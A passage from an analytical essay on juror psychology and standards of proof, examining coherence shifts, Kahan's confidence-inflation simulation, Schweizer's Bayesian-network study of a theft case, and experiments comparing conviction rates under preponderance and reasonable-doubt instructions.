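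A more serious weakness of the first version of the formula, in which *k* multiplies the overall log-odds, is that a perfectly balanced case still feels balanced however large *k* is. Yet most students in the Quest experiment felt sure about a case that split them almost evenly, so a better model has to let a slight early lean toward one side grow.

### Kahan's simulation

The law professor Dan Kahan built such a model in *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning*, a 2016 post on the Cultural Cognition blog. His imaginary fact-finder reads the first items of evidence fairly. As she becomes more confident of one outcome, she inflates the likelihood ratios of later items in its favour and revises the earlier ones. Kahan calls this "rolling, recursive confirmation bias".

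He first gave her eight items of evidence, four for the prosecution and four for the defence, which should have cancelled out and left her at even odds. Instead, she became extremely confident of guilt or of innocence, depending on the order of the items.

Kahan then generated 100 random cases. Each had four prosecution items, with likelihood ratios drawn from the range 1.05 to 20, and four defence items, with ratios drawn from the reciprocals of that range. The biased fact-finder saw far fewer of these cases as close than an unbiased one would have. With a conviction threshold of 0.95, she made many more false convictions than false acquittals. To get a steadier estimate of the error rates, Kahan ran 1,000 sets of 100 cases.

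He invented all the parameters, which he describes as "ginned up for purposes of illustration". The simulation therefore shows what follows from his assumptions and is not evidence of how often real juries make mistakes.

Kahan's rule for the inflation also appears to contain a mistake. He states that the fact-finder overweights the evidence by one "deciban" each time the odds rise by one unit, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 3:1, and that at 10:1 she therefore overvalues it by a factor of 2. His earlier Cultural Cognition post, *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!*, explains the deciban, which Alan Turing thought was about the smallest difference in likelihood a person could perceive. It is a tenth of a likelihood ratio of 10 on a logarithmic scale, or a ratio of about 1.25. Going from 1:1 to 10:1 takes nine steps, and nine decibans multiply to a factor of about 8, while a factor of 2 is only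 about three decibans.

Perhaps Kahan meant that each step adds a tenth to the weight of the evidence, which would give a factor of 1.9 at 10:1. Even this milder rule is powerful. Suppose each prosecution item has a true likelihood ratio of 2, each defence item a true ratio of 1/2, and the fact-finder hears the whole prosecution case first:

| Item | True ratio | Inflation factor | Ratio as she reads it | Her odds of guilt | Warranted odds |
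|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prosecution 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Prosecution 3 | 2 | 1.34 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 8 |
| Prosecution 4 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 49 | 16 |
| Defence 1 | 1/2 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 142 | 8 |

The first defence item should halve the odds. But by then she is inflating her confidence so heavily that she takes it as evidence of guilt, and the other three defence items make her surer. If the defence went first, she would become just as sure of innocence. If the two sides took turns, starting with the prosecution, the same eight items would leave her at about 65%.

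The rule is probably too strong in either form. A juror may explain away an alibi, but an ordinary alibi would probably seldom make her surer of guilt. The prediction about order is also doubtful. If early leanings reinforce themselves, the side that presents strong evidence first should have the advantage. But in two mock-trial experiments with 221 and 332 participants, the evidence that came last consistently had more influence, whether or not participants had stated a leaning halfway through. People may well be more willing to reconsider than Kahan's fact-finder.

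Kahan's claim about what causes the bias does not depend on the parameters. In the abstract of a lecture at the University of Oxford, he disputes that judges can manage jurors' biases by skilfully applying the rules of evidence. He says exposure to "a compelling piece of evidence" is enough to trigger the bias. A judge can exclude a gruesome photograph that proves little, but excluding a sound fingerprint match because it is persuasive would make the verdict less accurate.

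### Which errors become more common

Kahan attributes the excess of false convictions to the high threshold for conviction. A fact-finder should acquit in a close case, so wrongly becoming sure of innocence doesn't change her verdict, but wrongly becoming sure of guilt leads her to convict. He expects the two kinds of error to balance under a 50% threshold.

Kahan is right about close cases, but the result also depends on how many strong cases there are. He drew the prosecution and defence items from mirror-image ranges, so his random cases favour each side equally often. By a rough calculation, an unbiased reader would be at least 95% confident of guilt in only about 7 in 100 of them. Inflated confidence could therefore cause mistaken acquittals in at most those 7 cases, but mistaken convictions in all of the other 93. A court where prosecutors had already dropped their weaker cases would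 see a much larger share of strong ones.

For example, two imaginary courts each try 1,000 defendants under a 95% threshold for conviction. The evidence supports an 85% probability of guilt in every case in the first court and a 97% probability in every case in the second. In both courts, jurors initially lean towards guilt in 900 cases and towards innocence in 100, then become confident enough to vote accordingly.

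| | Cases worth 85% | Cases worth 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted, accurate confidence | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent people convicted, inflated confidence | 135 | 27 |
| Guilty people acquitted, accurate confidence | 850 | 0 |
| Guilty people acquitted, inflated confidence | 85 | 97 |

In the first court, inflation leads jurors to convict 135 innocent people and 765 guilty ones who would otherwise have gone free. This does more harm than good if a false conviction is nineteen times as bad as a false acquittal. In the second court, inflation leads jurors to acquit three innocent people and 97 guilty ones whom they would otherwise have convicted. The log-odds formula doesn't capture these extra acquittals, because it always increases confidence in the direction the evidence as a whole supports.

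The direction of early leanings matters as much as the mix of cases. In the online murder case that Read and colleagues used, most participants acquitted, so most of those whose ratings shifted moved towards innocence. Real jurors may lean differently. The judge tells them to presume the defendant innocent, but they also know that the police and a prosecutor picked him out. The prosecution usually presents its evidence first, which would help it if Kahan is right about order and hurt it if the last evidence counts most.

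Laudan objected to basing the standard on confidence. *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* reports that he also held that the standard lets a large number of guilty defendants go free. These complaints are compatible because, if jurors vote according to how sure they feel, a persuasive defence can inflate their confidence in a false story just as a persuasive prosecution can.

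## Do people convict on less than the standard they state?

Simon's first premise is that fact-finders apply the standard of proof to how sure they feel. If they did this in numbers, they would convict only when they put the probability of guilt at least as high as the figure they think a conviction requires. But in an experiment by the Swiss legal scholar Mark Schweizer, most of the people who convicted put the probability of guilt below their own figure.

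Schweizer mainly wanted to compare two ways of judging evidence. In holistic evaluation, a fact-finder forms an overall impression of the evidence. In atomistic evaluation, she rates each item separately and combines the ratings by a rule. Schweizer expected the atomistic method to reduce coherence shifts, because it makes people consider how likely each item would be if their view of the case were wrong.

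### The stolen money

Schweizer used a German version of the theft case from *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a case other researchers have also used. The defendant, Jason Wells in the original, is called Hans H. in the German version and is a 34-year-old married man who works for a construction company.

One evening €5,200 disappears from a company's safe. Hans is one of eight people with access to it. The company recently refused him a promotion, and he has a criminal record for an attempted burglary at the age of 18. Someone last opened the safe at 7.14 pm. A technician testifies that he saw Hans leave the room with the safe in it at about 7.15, and a surveillance camera filmed a car leaving the building at 7.17. Hans drives the same rare kind of car, but the number plate in the footage is illegible.

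The next day Hans repaid a bank loan of €4,870. Like the original suspect, he claims the money came from a relative with a flower shop, here his sister-in-law, and he has no receipt. He doesn't call her as a witness, and readers never learn why. In his favour, a woman named Silvia saw him at a school function at 8 pm, in different clothes from the ones he wore at work. The journey is hard to make in under 40 minutes at that time of day, which would have left him about three minutes to change.

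Schweizer invited 120 people to a laboratory at the University of Erfurt, most of them students of education or psychology. He lost six to a computer fault and excluded 16 whose ratings he could not use, which left 98. They read the case, said whether they thought Hans was guilty of taking the money, and estimated the probability that he was.

Sixty-one convicted and 37 acquitted. On average, those who convicted put the probability of guilt at 80.4%, and those who acquitted put it at 45.0%, a gap similar to the one Glöckner and Engel had found. Only those who convicted were sure of their view of the facts. Those who acquitted thought, on average, that Hans was almost as likely to be guilty as innocent.

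### From separate ratings to one probability

For the atomistic part, Schweizer asked participants eleven pairs of questions to get the two probabilities in each likelihood ratio. In one pair, they estimated how likely the technician would be to testify that he saw Hans leave the office if Hans did leave, and how likely if Hans did not. Participants also gave a starting probability of guilt, which averaged 22.9%. They based it on Hans being one of eight people with access and on his motive and record.

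Schweizer combined each participant's answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each proposition to those it directly affects. The technician's testimony bears on guilt in two steps: a thief would have had to leave the office, and if Hans left it, the technician was more likely to report seeing him. The people who convicted gave these average answers:

| | If yes | If no |
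|---|---|---|
| Did Hans take the money? Chance that he left the office at 7.15 | 74.7% | 41.8% |
| Did Hans leave the office? Chance that the technician testifies to it | 89.3% | 23.6% |

If Hans is guilty, the technician could have given this testimony because Hans left the office, or by mistake although he did not. The total probability of the testimony is

0.747 × 0.893 + 0.253 × 0.236 = 0.73.

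If Hans is innocent, it is

0.418 × 0.893 + 0.582 × 0.236 = 0.51.

The likelihood ratio is 0.73/0.51, or about 1.4. The testimony is fairly good evidence that Hans left the office (a ratio of 3.8) but poor evidence that he stole anything, because an innocent employee might well have left at the same time. The people who convicted had an average starting probability of 24%, or odds of 0.32 to 1. Multiplying by 1.4 gives odds of 0.45 to 1, or 31%.

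The software does this for the whole case at once and allows for items that depend on one another. Fully describing how eleven yes-or-no propositions might combine would take 2,047 probabilities. The arrows reduce that to 22, because each proposition needs only its probabilities given the propositions that directly affect it.

In a constraint-satisfaction network, a growing belief in guilt makes the evidence for guilt look stronger. Belief in guilt can also raise the probability that the technician saw the right man in a Bayesian network, but the likelihoods that the participant supplied stay fixed, so no evidence is counted twice.

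### The two groups converge

Here are the average probabilities of guilt:

| | Convicted (61 people) | Acquitted (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate, before rating the items | 80.4% | 45.0% |
| Own estimate, after rating the items | 75.7% | 45.1% |
| Computed from their ratings | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Computed, ignoring the missing witness | 50.5% | 40.5% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 35 percentage points to 6, which is small enough to be due to chance. Rating the items had little effect by itself. Participants had just given answers that implied similar probabilities of guilt, but when Schweizer asked for their overall estimates again, the two groups were still about 30 points apart.

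Schweizer concludes that evaluating the evidence as a whole hides uncertainty that evaluating each item separately preserves. The individual ratings partly support him, since convictors and acquitters weighed the evidence in much the same way. Only one of the average likelihoods differed significantly between them, and that difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The convictors even treated Silvia's testimony as stronger evidence that Hans was at the school than the acquitters did, which is the opposite of what a coherence shift should produce.

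This is surprising because earlier experiments with the same case found that ratings shifted with the verdict. Different questions may explain the different results. In the murder case that Read and colleagues used, people rated whether a technician's identification made it likely that the man hurrying out of an office was the defendant. Anyone who thinks the defendant is guilty has some reason to agree. Schweizer asked how likely the testimony would be if Hans had left the office, and how likely it would be if he had not. Neither answer should depend on whether he actually left. Imagining both possibilities may undo the shift, as Schweizer believes. Or some of what earlier researchers recorded as coherence shifts may have been reasonable inference from the verdict back to the facts.

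A more mundane explanation is that many participants could not express their views in these numbers. If people in both groups answered haphazardly, their averages would converge whatever they believed. The answers were erratic. Schweizer had predicted that the probabilities he computed for participants would vary less than their own estimates, but the standard deviation rose from 28.8 points to 36.4 for the computed probabilities. Many participants gave likelihoods of 0% or 100%, and small changes near those limits have huge effects. Raising a likelihood from 0.1% to 1% multiplies it by ten, while the same increase from 60.1% to 61% hardly matters.

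Extreme answers also account for the 16 exclusions. One woman gave a 0% chance that Hans was at the school, whether or not he had left the building at 7.17, and a 0% chance that Silvia would wrongly report seeing him there. On those figures Silvia could not have testified as she did, so the network had no solution. Including the 16 people would have widened the original gap, because the excluded convictors averaged 80.2% and the excluded acquitters 23.1%. But nobody can tell whether a better set of questions would have narrowed the gap between these convictors and acquitters too.

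Still, participants on average correctly treated the loan repayment as incriminating if the money had not come from the sister-in-law and as worthless evidence if it had, so their answers were not just noise. The convergence probably reflects some real agreement about the evidence, but by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the true gap between the computed averages could be as large as 21 points.

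### How much depends on the missing witness

The computed probabilities depend heavily on how the network models Hans's failure to call his sister-in-law. The convictors' average answers imply that this failure was about seven times as likely if the money had not come from her as if it had, which makes it the strongest item in the case. Leaving it out lowers the computed probability of guilt by about 20 points in both groups.

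Schweizer thinks a court should ignore the witness's absence, because the prosecution could have called her too. If her absence is ignored, the participants who convicted were 30 points surer of guilt than their own ratings justified, and even their ratings implied only a 50% chance of guilt. If it is counted, they were 11 points too sure, and those who acquitted were 18 points less sure of guilt than their ratings justified. Participants may well have held her absence against Hans in their overall impressions, as they did in their ratings, so 30 points is probably too high an estimate of how much the convictors' confidence was inflated.

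With the witness included, average confidence in guilt across all 98 people was about the same whether computed by the network (66.7%) or estimated by the people themselves (67.0%).

Schweizer also designed the network himself and used the same arrows for everybody. A second arrangement he tried produced similar averages of 67.9% and 59.7%. Real jurors may also start from a higher probability than these participants did. In a survey Simon cites, laypeople put the chance of a defendant's guilt at close to 50% before hearing any evidence.

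### Convicting below one's own threshold

After participants had given their verdicts and estimates, Schweizer asked how probable guilt must be for a criminal conviction. Those who had convicted answered 93.1% on average, and those who had acquitted answered 95.9%. He then showed them a definition from Germany's Federal Supreme Court, which requires enough certainty to overcome reasonable doubt but not absolute certainty. They thought this definition required a much lower probability, 73.1% and 76.4% respectively.

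The next table counts how many of the 61 convictors reached each threshold.

| Threshold | By their own estimate | By the computed probability | Computed, ignoring the missing witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own figure | 11 | 19 | 10 |
| The person's reading of the German standard | 38 | 36 | 19 |

Of the 61 people who convicted Hans, 50 put the probability of his guilt below the level they said a conviction requires, and 23 put it below even their own reading of the German standard.

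Using the computed probabilities does not consistently make convictions rarer. When the calculation included the missing witness, 19 convictors had computed probabilities above their own thresholds, while only 11 had estimated probabilities that high themselves. Eight people who had acquitted also had computed probabilities above their thresholds. The computed probabilities were lower on average for convictors, but they were more spread out, and more people were near 100%. Clearly fewer people reached the German standard only when Schweizer ignored the witness.

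These counts are a problem for the simplest version of the argument that confidence inflation lets weak cases pass. In that version, a juror requires 93% confidence to convict, the evidence supports 69%, and coherence shifts raise her confidence above 93%. In most of Schweizer's convictions, the person's confidence was still below their stated standard. Inflation may have raised these people's confidence to 80%, but it cannot explain why they convicted at a level they considered too low.

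Some of the shortfall comes from impossible thresholds. Forty-two participants said a conviction requires 100%, and the group averages imply that about 27 of them voted to convict. Even if all 27 fell short, about 23 others must have missed a lower threshold they had set themselves.

The order of the questions probably matters more. Schweizer asked participants whether they considered Hans guilty of taking the money before asking about any threshold. Someone who thinks it 80% likely that he took it might say yes because she believes he did it, without considering whether it was proved. A juror who has just heard a judge explain reasonable doubt has less reason to confuse belief with proof.

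The threshold may also move. *The dynamics of reasonable doubt* (Scurich, 2012) reports three studies that tracked mock jurors' implicit threshold, the probability of guilt at which they were in practice willing to convict. It fell when incriminating evidence came in and rose when exculpatory evidence did. The further it moved, the more confident jurors were in their decisions. Scurich attributes this to the same desire for consistency that produces coherence shifts. A case close to the threshold is uncomfortable to decide, and a juror can make it feel clearer by changing either her view of the evidence or how much evidence she requires.

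If Scurich is right, weak cases can also pass without any inflated estimate of guilt. But when asked afterwards, Schweizer's convictors still stated a threshold of 93%, nearly as high as the acquitters'. If their thresholds fell while they were deciding, they either did not notice or did not express the change in numbers.

### What people mean by 85% or 100%

Surveys also give reason to doubt that people use the thresholds they state. In most of the studies Simon reviews, the average threshold for beyond reasonable doubt is about 85%, a little below the usual 90%. But one large sample averaged only 64%, and in another study the average ranged from 79% to 94% when the researchers changed the details of the case.

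Many people say they would need to be certain to convict. Almost 70% of a sample of Michigan jurors gave a threshold of 100%, as did more than half of 500 Canadians eligible for jury service. In a large British survey, half of the jurors and almost a third of the legal professionals and magistrates did too.

Laypeople also do not seem to set their thresholds by Kaplan's formula, which derives the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. When Simon and his colleagues asked respondents to compare false convictions with false acquittals, the most common answer was that they are equally bad. Under the formula, that answer implies a threshold of 50%, which almost nobody gives for a criminal case.

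Jurors may not even give clearly different percentages for different standards of proof. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) cites an older survey in which Rita James Simon and Linda Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express the two main standards as percentages. The judges gave 89% for reasonable doubt and 61% for preponderance of the evidence, while the jurors gave 79% and 77%. Twenty-five jurors are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that jurors are not used to expressing proof as a percentage.

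Dan Simon concludes that jurors may decide by how strongly they believe the evidence of guilt, without consulting a probability. On that reading, Schweizer's participants who convicted felt convinced, and 80% was the number they gave when he asked for one. This preserves the premise that fact-finders go by how sure they feel, but makes it harder to test. If people can't reliably put a number on that feeling, a researcher cannot show that somebody convicted without feeling sure enough.

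### Juries that called the evidence weak

Words may work better than percentages. Eisenberg and colleagues used questionnaires from felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, in 2000 and 2001. Jurors and judges rated the evidence for conviction from 1, the weakest, to 7, the strongest. The judges also recorded what verdict they would have given, and they did so before the jury returned. For 275 trials, the researchers had a jury rating, a jury verdict and the judge's verdict:

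| Average rating by the jury | Trials | Jury convicted | Judge would have convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 or 2) | 29 | 5 (17%) | 12 (41%) |
| Medium (3, 4 or 5) | 149 | 91 (61%) | 118 (79%) |
| Strong (6 or 7) | 97 | 95 (98%) | 94 (97%) |

Simon finds the convictions on medium and weak evidence troubling. The 61% figure is less alarming than it looks, because "medium" includes a rating of 5, which favours the prosecution, and juries convicted in over 90% of the trials they rated 5. Jurors may well rate evidence as middling on a seven-point scale and still have no reasonable doubt. The judge would also have convicted in 81 of the 91 medium cases that ended in conviction.

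The convictions on weak evidence are harder to explain away, but there were only five. Each rating is an average over the jurors who returned a form, and some of them may have voted guilty under pressure from the majority while still thinking the evidence was weak. The judges faced no such pressure, since each rated the evidence alone, but they would still have convicted in seven of the 26 trials in which they called the evidence weak. Their verdicts were hypothetical, though, and they might have been more careful if they had been deciding the cases.

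A coherence account does not easily explain why jurors would convict on evidence they still call weak. If jurors reinterpret the evidence until it supports their verdict, those who convict should end up thinking it strong. Court staff handed out the juror questionnaires only after the verdict, so jurors' views had time to shift. Yet after 96 of the 191 convictions, the jury's average rating of the evidence was medium or weak. Coherence shifts may be smaller in real trials than in the laboratory, or some jurors may convict for reasons that don't change their opinion of the evidence, such as a lower threshold of the kind Scurich describes.

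Jurors' ratings of the evidence may still have risen somewhat to match the verdict before jurors filled in the forms. If so, the five juries that called the evidence weak would have thought it even weaker at the start, which would make these verdicts look worse.

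## Does a stricter instruction still work when confidence is inflated?

A judge cannot keep jurors' confidence from rising, but she can tell them how confident they must be to convict. Schweizer's participants mostly convicted when their confidence was below the figures they named themselves, so a stricter instruction may not change anything. Still, people may respond to the wording of a standard even if they cannot turn it into a percentage. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same case under different standards of proof and comparing their conviction rates.

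Confidence inflation could make a stricter standard less effective by pushing nearly all jurors to an extreme. A juror who feels 98% sure of guilt will reach the same verdict under the civil and criminal standards, and so will one who feels 10% sure. Raising the standard from civil to criminal changes the verdicts only of jurors whose confidence falls between the two. A stricter standard might also cause larger coherence shifts. A juror who leans towards guilt and hears that she must be firmly convinced could keep reinterpreting the evidence until her confidence meets that standard.

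### What a fall in convictions can prove

The log-odds illustration shows how much it would matter if jurors' confidence crowded at the extremes. Suppose jurors try 100 cases in which the probability of guilt supported by the evidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and they again multiply the log-odds of guilt by *k*.

| *k* | Convictions under a 50% standard | Convictions under a 90% standard | Weakest case that meets the 90% standard |
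|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 75% |
| 4 | 50 | 37 | 63% |
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 55% |

If the jurors' confidence is accurate, raising the standard from 50% to 90% cuts convictions from 50 to 10. With a *k* of 4, it cuts them only to 37, because jurors convict once the evidence supports a 63% probability of guilt. Convictions fall in every row, so an experimenter who sees them fall can conclude that the stricter standard still has some effect. But unless she knows what probability of guilt the evidence supports in each case, she can't tell whether jurors are convicting only when it reaches 90%.

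A stricter standard can therefore produce fewer convictions than a laxer one without achieving the law's aim of confining convictions to cases of the intended certainty. Simon's argument that weak cases pass is about this second, absolute effect, but most of the experiments measure only the first, relative one.

### The stolen money under two standards

Glöckner and Engel tested whether stronger coherence shifts cancel out a stricter standard. They gave mock jurors the stolen-money case with American model instructions for either preponderance of the evidence or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. As intended, jurors convicted less often under the stricter standard, and coherence shifts did not undermine this effect.

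In a 2008 working paper on three experiments, Glöckner and Engel found that the standard of proof moved verdicts in the intended direction. The size of the coherence shifts varied with the verdict people gave and the probabilities stated in the case.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that jurors adjust their reading of the evidence to meet whatever standard the judge sets. If they did, the strict instruction would have produced larger shifts and little or no drop in convictions. The results are much weaker evidence on whether the shifts do any harm, because jurors whose confidence was inflated equally under both standards would also convict less often under the stricter one, as in the table.

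Glöckner and Engel asked participants for the minimum probability of guilt that a conviction required. The answers for the two standards were too close together, so they gave little sign that the instructions had worked. The instructions therefore changed participants' decisions more than their stated percentages. This fits the suspicion raised by the surveys of thresholds that people do not decide by consulting a percentage.

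### Was it the standard or the presumption of innocence?

Simon, who read the 2013 study in draft, describes its result differently. He says the standard of proof had no appreciable effect by itself, and conviction rates fell only when the stricter standard came with an instruction on the presumption of innocence. He gives the rates as 44% without either and 18% with both.

Participants in the treatments behind the 44% believed they were deciding an arbitration under the preponderance standard, while those in the treatments behind the 18% believed they were deciding a criminal case under reasonable doubt. Because the name of the proceeding and the presumption changed along with the standard, the drop from 44% to 18% is larger than the effect of the standard alone. If Glöckner and Engel meant the combined effect of all three changes when they wrote that the instructions worked, their summary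 and Simon's are compatible. They may also have revised the analysis between the draft and the published article.

The constraint-satisfaction model gives a good reason why the presumption of innocence might do more than the standard of proof. In the toy network, a slight initial lean determined whether the juror became sure of guilt or of innocence. The juror who leaned towards guilt settled at a belief of 0.8, so a higher threshold would have stopped her from convicting only if it was above that, whereas a small change to her starting point would have reversed her verdict. If confidence really does run to extremes, a judge who wants fewer convictions should try to influence where jurors start, which is what the presumption of innocence addresses.

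The evidence that the presumption of innocence restrains jurors is mixed. Simon cites one laboratory simulation in which it did so with mock jurors. In another, mock jurors started with a low probability of guilt but abandoned it as soon as the prosecution began presenting evidence. Some jurors also misunderstand the instruction. In a survey of people who had served on juries in Wyoming, 40% took the charges as evidence of guilt. Almost a quarter of instructed Florida jurors thought they should convict if the two sides' evidence was equally reasonable, although the presumption is supposed to settle such a tie in the defendant's favor.

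The label could also account for part of the effect. People may be more reluctant to call a man a criminal than to rule against him in an arbitration, whatever the judge says about proof.

### Other comparisons of the same case

In an experiment that was unpublished when Simon reported it, he and his colleagues told all 293 jury-eligible participants that the procedure was an arbitration, so that nobody would apply the presumption of innocence. The share who found against the defendant was 65% under preponderance of the evidence and 48% under reasonable doubt. If the two groups were about the same size, the true drop is probably between 6 and 28 percentage points. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, and it suggests that a stricter standard can lower convictions even without the presumption.

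The social psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr compared the two standards in 1988 and found a smaller and less certain difference. Participants who decided alone convicted at the same rate under both standards, and the difference among those who had deliberated in groups was only marginally significant. In 1979 Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman had found fewer convictions among mock jurors who were told about both the presumption of innocence and reasonable doubt before hearing the evidence. Simon warns that their study had few participants, and the design cannot separate the effects of the two instructions.

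| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Convicted in the laxer condition | Convicted in the stricter condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | Standard only | 65% | 48% |
| MacCoun and Kerr, after deliberation | Standard only | 42% | 26% |
| Kassin and Wrightsman | Standard and presumption | 56% | 35% |
| Glöckner and Engel | Standard, presumption and type of proceeding | 44% | 18% |

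The drops range from 16 to 26 points, and the two smallest come from the experiments that varied only the standard. Averaging them would be a mistake because the cases and participants differed and the bottom two rows include other changes. Every drop is in the direction the law intends. The exceptions are MacCoun and Kerr's individual jurors and the treatments that, by Simon's reading of the draft, used the standard alone. On balance, a stricter standard probably lowers convictions somewhat, and it lowers them more when a judge combines it with the presumption of innocence.

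It is uncertain how far this carries over to a courtroom. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, a meta-analysis of mock-trial research, lists what makes such a study realistic: accurate legal directions, evidence presented by trained actors, and jurors from the community instead of students. An experiment with a written case lacks at least the second. A real judge also explains the standard aloud to jurors who know that somebody may go to prison, and they may well give the instruction more weight than someone reading it on a screen would.

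In the second study of *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, the standard of proof affected how many people convicted but not the pattern of coherence shifts.

Like Glöckner and Engel's result, this suggests that people do not shift further just because the standard is higher. It is also slightly puzzling, because in the same paper the people whose ratings had shifted most were the most confident. If jurors convict when their confidence passes the standard, a higher standard should screen out the less confident ones, and those who still convict should show larger shifts on average. The difference may have been too small to detect, since a constant pattern does not prove that the shifts were exactly equal. Or people may not have compared their confidence with the standard this systematically.

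The finding is also somewhat discouraging, because a demand for near-certainty apparently does not make people read the evidence more soberly. Those who convict under the strict standard have reinterpreted the evidence to fit their verdict much as they would have under the lax one.

### The people in between

Conviction rates under two standards also roughly show how opinion is spread. In Simon's arbitration experiment, 35% of the people under the preponderance standard were not persuaded that the claim was probably true, and 48% of those under the criminal standard thought it was proved. If the two groups were alike to begin with, that leaves only about 17% who were persuaded enough for the preponderance standard but not for the criminal one.

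That is a small share of estimates in the middle range for a case that divided people so evenly. Suppose the participants' estimates of the probability followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 29 points, the same as among Schweizer's participants. If 65% of the estimates lay above 50%, only about 16% would lie above 90%. The stricter instruction would then have cut the rate to about 16%, but it cut it only to 48%.

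The gap could have several explanations. Participants' confidence may have clustered at the two extremes, as it did in the Quest experiment, so that more of them felt over 90% sure. They may instead have treated reasonable doubt as a much lower standard than 90%. On the same bell curve, a threshold of about 63% would produce the observed rate. They may also have required more than 50% under the civil standard, which would put the two thresholds closer together than they are in law. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, but under the first two, the stricter instruction lowers convictions and still lets through cases that fall short of the legal standard of proof.

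### Stricter, but how strict?

Engel quotes an official commentary on Pennsylvania's jury instructions that compares proof beyond reasonable doubt to heating a room to 75 degrees. In the commentary's example, nobody can hold the 75th degree in her hand, but one can sense that the room has reached it. Without a thermometer, people can easily tell which of two rooms is warmer, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a room is 75 degrees or 68, and they will judge it differently after an hour by the fire.

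Measuring the absolute level requires evidence of known strength. Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025) came close to that in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* by reducing each case to a single piece of evidence with a stated probability. They recruited 5,468 people online, each of whom read one paragraph and made one yes-or-no decision. Each legal scenario described a crime the protagonist might have committed and gave the probability, from 20% to 100%, with which investigators could link the evidence to him. Some participants received a definition of preponderance of the evidence, some a definition of reasonable doubt, and some no instruction about how sure to be.

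The researchers plotted how often participants answered yes against how strong the participants judged the evidence to be. The threshold is the judged strength at which half of the participants say yes. The researchers borrowed this analysis from the study of perception, where psychologists plot how often people report seeing a faint signal against the signal's strength.

They ran the same comparison on scenarios from fields such as medicine, science and finance. In a separate laboratory experiment, 72 people each judged 180 times whether dots on a screen were drifting together in one direction.

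| | No instruction | Preponderance | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal scenarios | 55% | 61% | 83% |
| Other scenarios | 36% | 52% | 66% |
| Moving dots | 52% | 65% | 71% |

The reasonable doubt standard clearly produced a higher threshold than preponderance in all three settings, even for a question about dots, where nobody's liberty is at stake. With samples of this size, it is hard to argue that the standard by itself has no effect.

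In the legal scenarios, participants' threshold for reasonable doubt was 83% (margin of error 79% to 86%), reliably below the 90% that lawyers usually have in mind. Their threshold for preponderance was 61%, reliably above the 50% that the law prescribes. The gap between the two thresholds was therefore 22 points, compared with about 40 in law.

Hartsough and colleagues found that people given no instruction were more lenient than people given either the civil or the criminal one. Their threshold in the legal scenarios was 55%, which is not far from the civil standard as the law defines it. Telling people to go by the preponderance of the evidence should therefore have relaxed them slightly, if it did anything, but it made them stricter. This contradicts earlier researchers' guess about why the thresholds under the two instructions might lie too close together, which was that people have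 a single natural threshold somewhere between the two standards and each instruction moves them only part of the way from it.

These thresholds also partly explain why so few participants in Simon's experiment fell between the two standards. If they required 61% and 83% confidence instead of 50% and 90%, the bell curve predicts that about 35% of them would find the claim proved beyond reasonable doubt, which is still below the 48% who did.

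Coherence shifts can have very little effect in a scenario with one item and one stated probability, because there is no alibi to discount or second witness to give more weight. The 83% is therefore best understood as the threshold people apply when their reading of the evidence stays largely the same. In a real trial, coherence shifts would also inflate jurors' confidence. With a threshold of 83% and a *k* of 2, jurors would convict in cases where the evidence supports a probability of guilt of just under 70%. This *k* is still invented, but the example shows how two moderate errors combine into a large one.

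For some readers, the true threshold for guilt may have been even lower than 83%. In the legal scenarios, the stated probability concerned whether the evidence was linked to the protagonist, for instance whether the DNA was his, while the question was whether he committed the crime. Someone could think it 90% likely that the DNA was his and only 80% likely that he was guilty. The researchers tried to word the scenarios so that the evidence could only have come from the perpetrator, but they acknowledge that some readers may still have made the distinction.

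The threshold may also change. In Scurich's studies, it fell as incriminating evidence accumulated. An experiment in which each person sees one item and answers once could not detect this.

### An error in the other direction

The mock jurors in Glöckner and Engel's experiments seem to have been too strict. In the 2008 paper, Glöckner and Engel report fewer convictions than they expected under both standards. One version of the case included figures, such as the eyewitness's high confidence and the rarity of the car, that put the probability of Hans's guilt above 99.9%. Anyone who took those figures at face value should have convicted under either standard. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) used this version again in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*.

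This is the opposite of what Simon's argument predicts, and it deserves some weight. The typical mistake in this case, if it was one, was to acquit a man who was almost certainly guilty given the numbers.

The 18% conviction rate may not have been a mistake, because the 99.9% figure depends on how the story is converted into numbers. A highly confident witness is not necessarily right as often as her confidence suggests, and a sensible juror discounts her testimony accordingly. The probability Schweizer computed from his own participants' ratings of the same story averaged 67%. A fact-finder who accepted that figure should convict under the civil standard and acquit under the criminal one. Nobody can say whether 18% is too low or too high without first settling how probable guilt is on the evidence, which may be impossible for an invented case.

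This is why the absolute effect has been so hard to test. An experimenter needs cases whose true strength she knows, as in Hartsough's single-item scenarios, but which are also rich enough for coherence shifts to occur, as in the theft. Richer cases tend to have a true strength that is harder to know.

### A standard cannot improve the reading of the evidence

Simon points out that verdicts would not necessarily become more accurate even if a judge's instruction led every juror to require exactly the right level of confidence. He calls the standard "merely a sorting mechanism" that cannot itself tell the guilty from the innocent. It sorts defendants by how guilty they look to the fact-finder. If that impression tracks actual guilt poorly, a high standard will free both innocent and guilty defendants.

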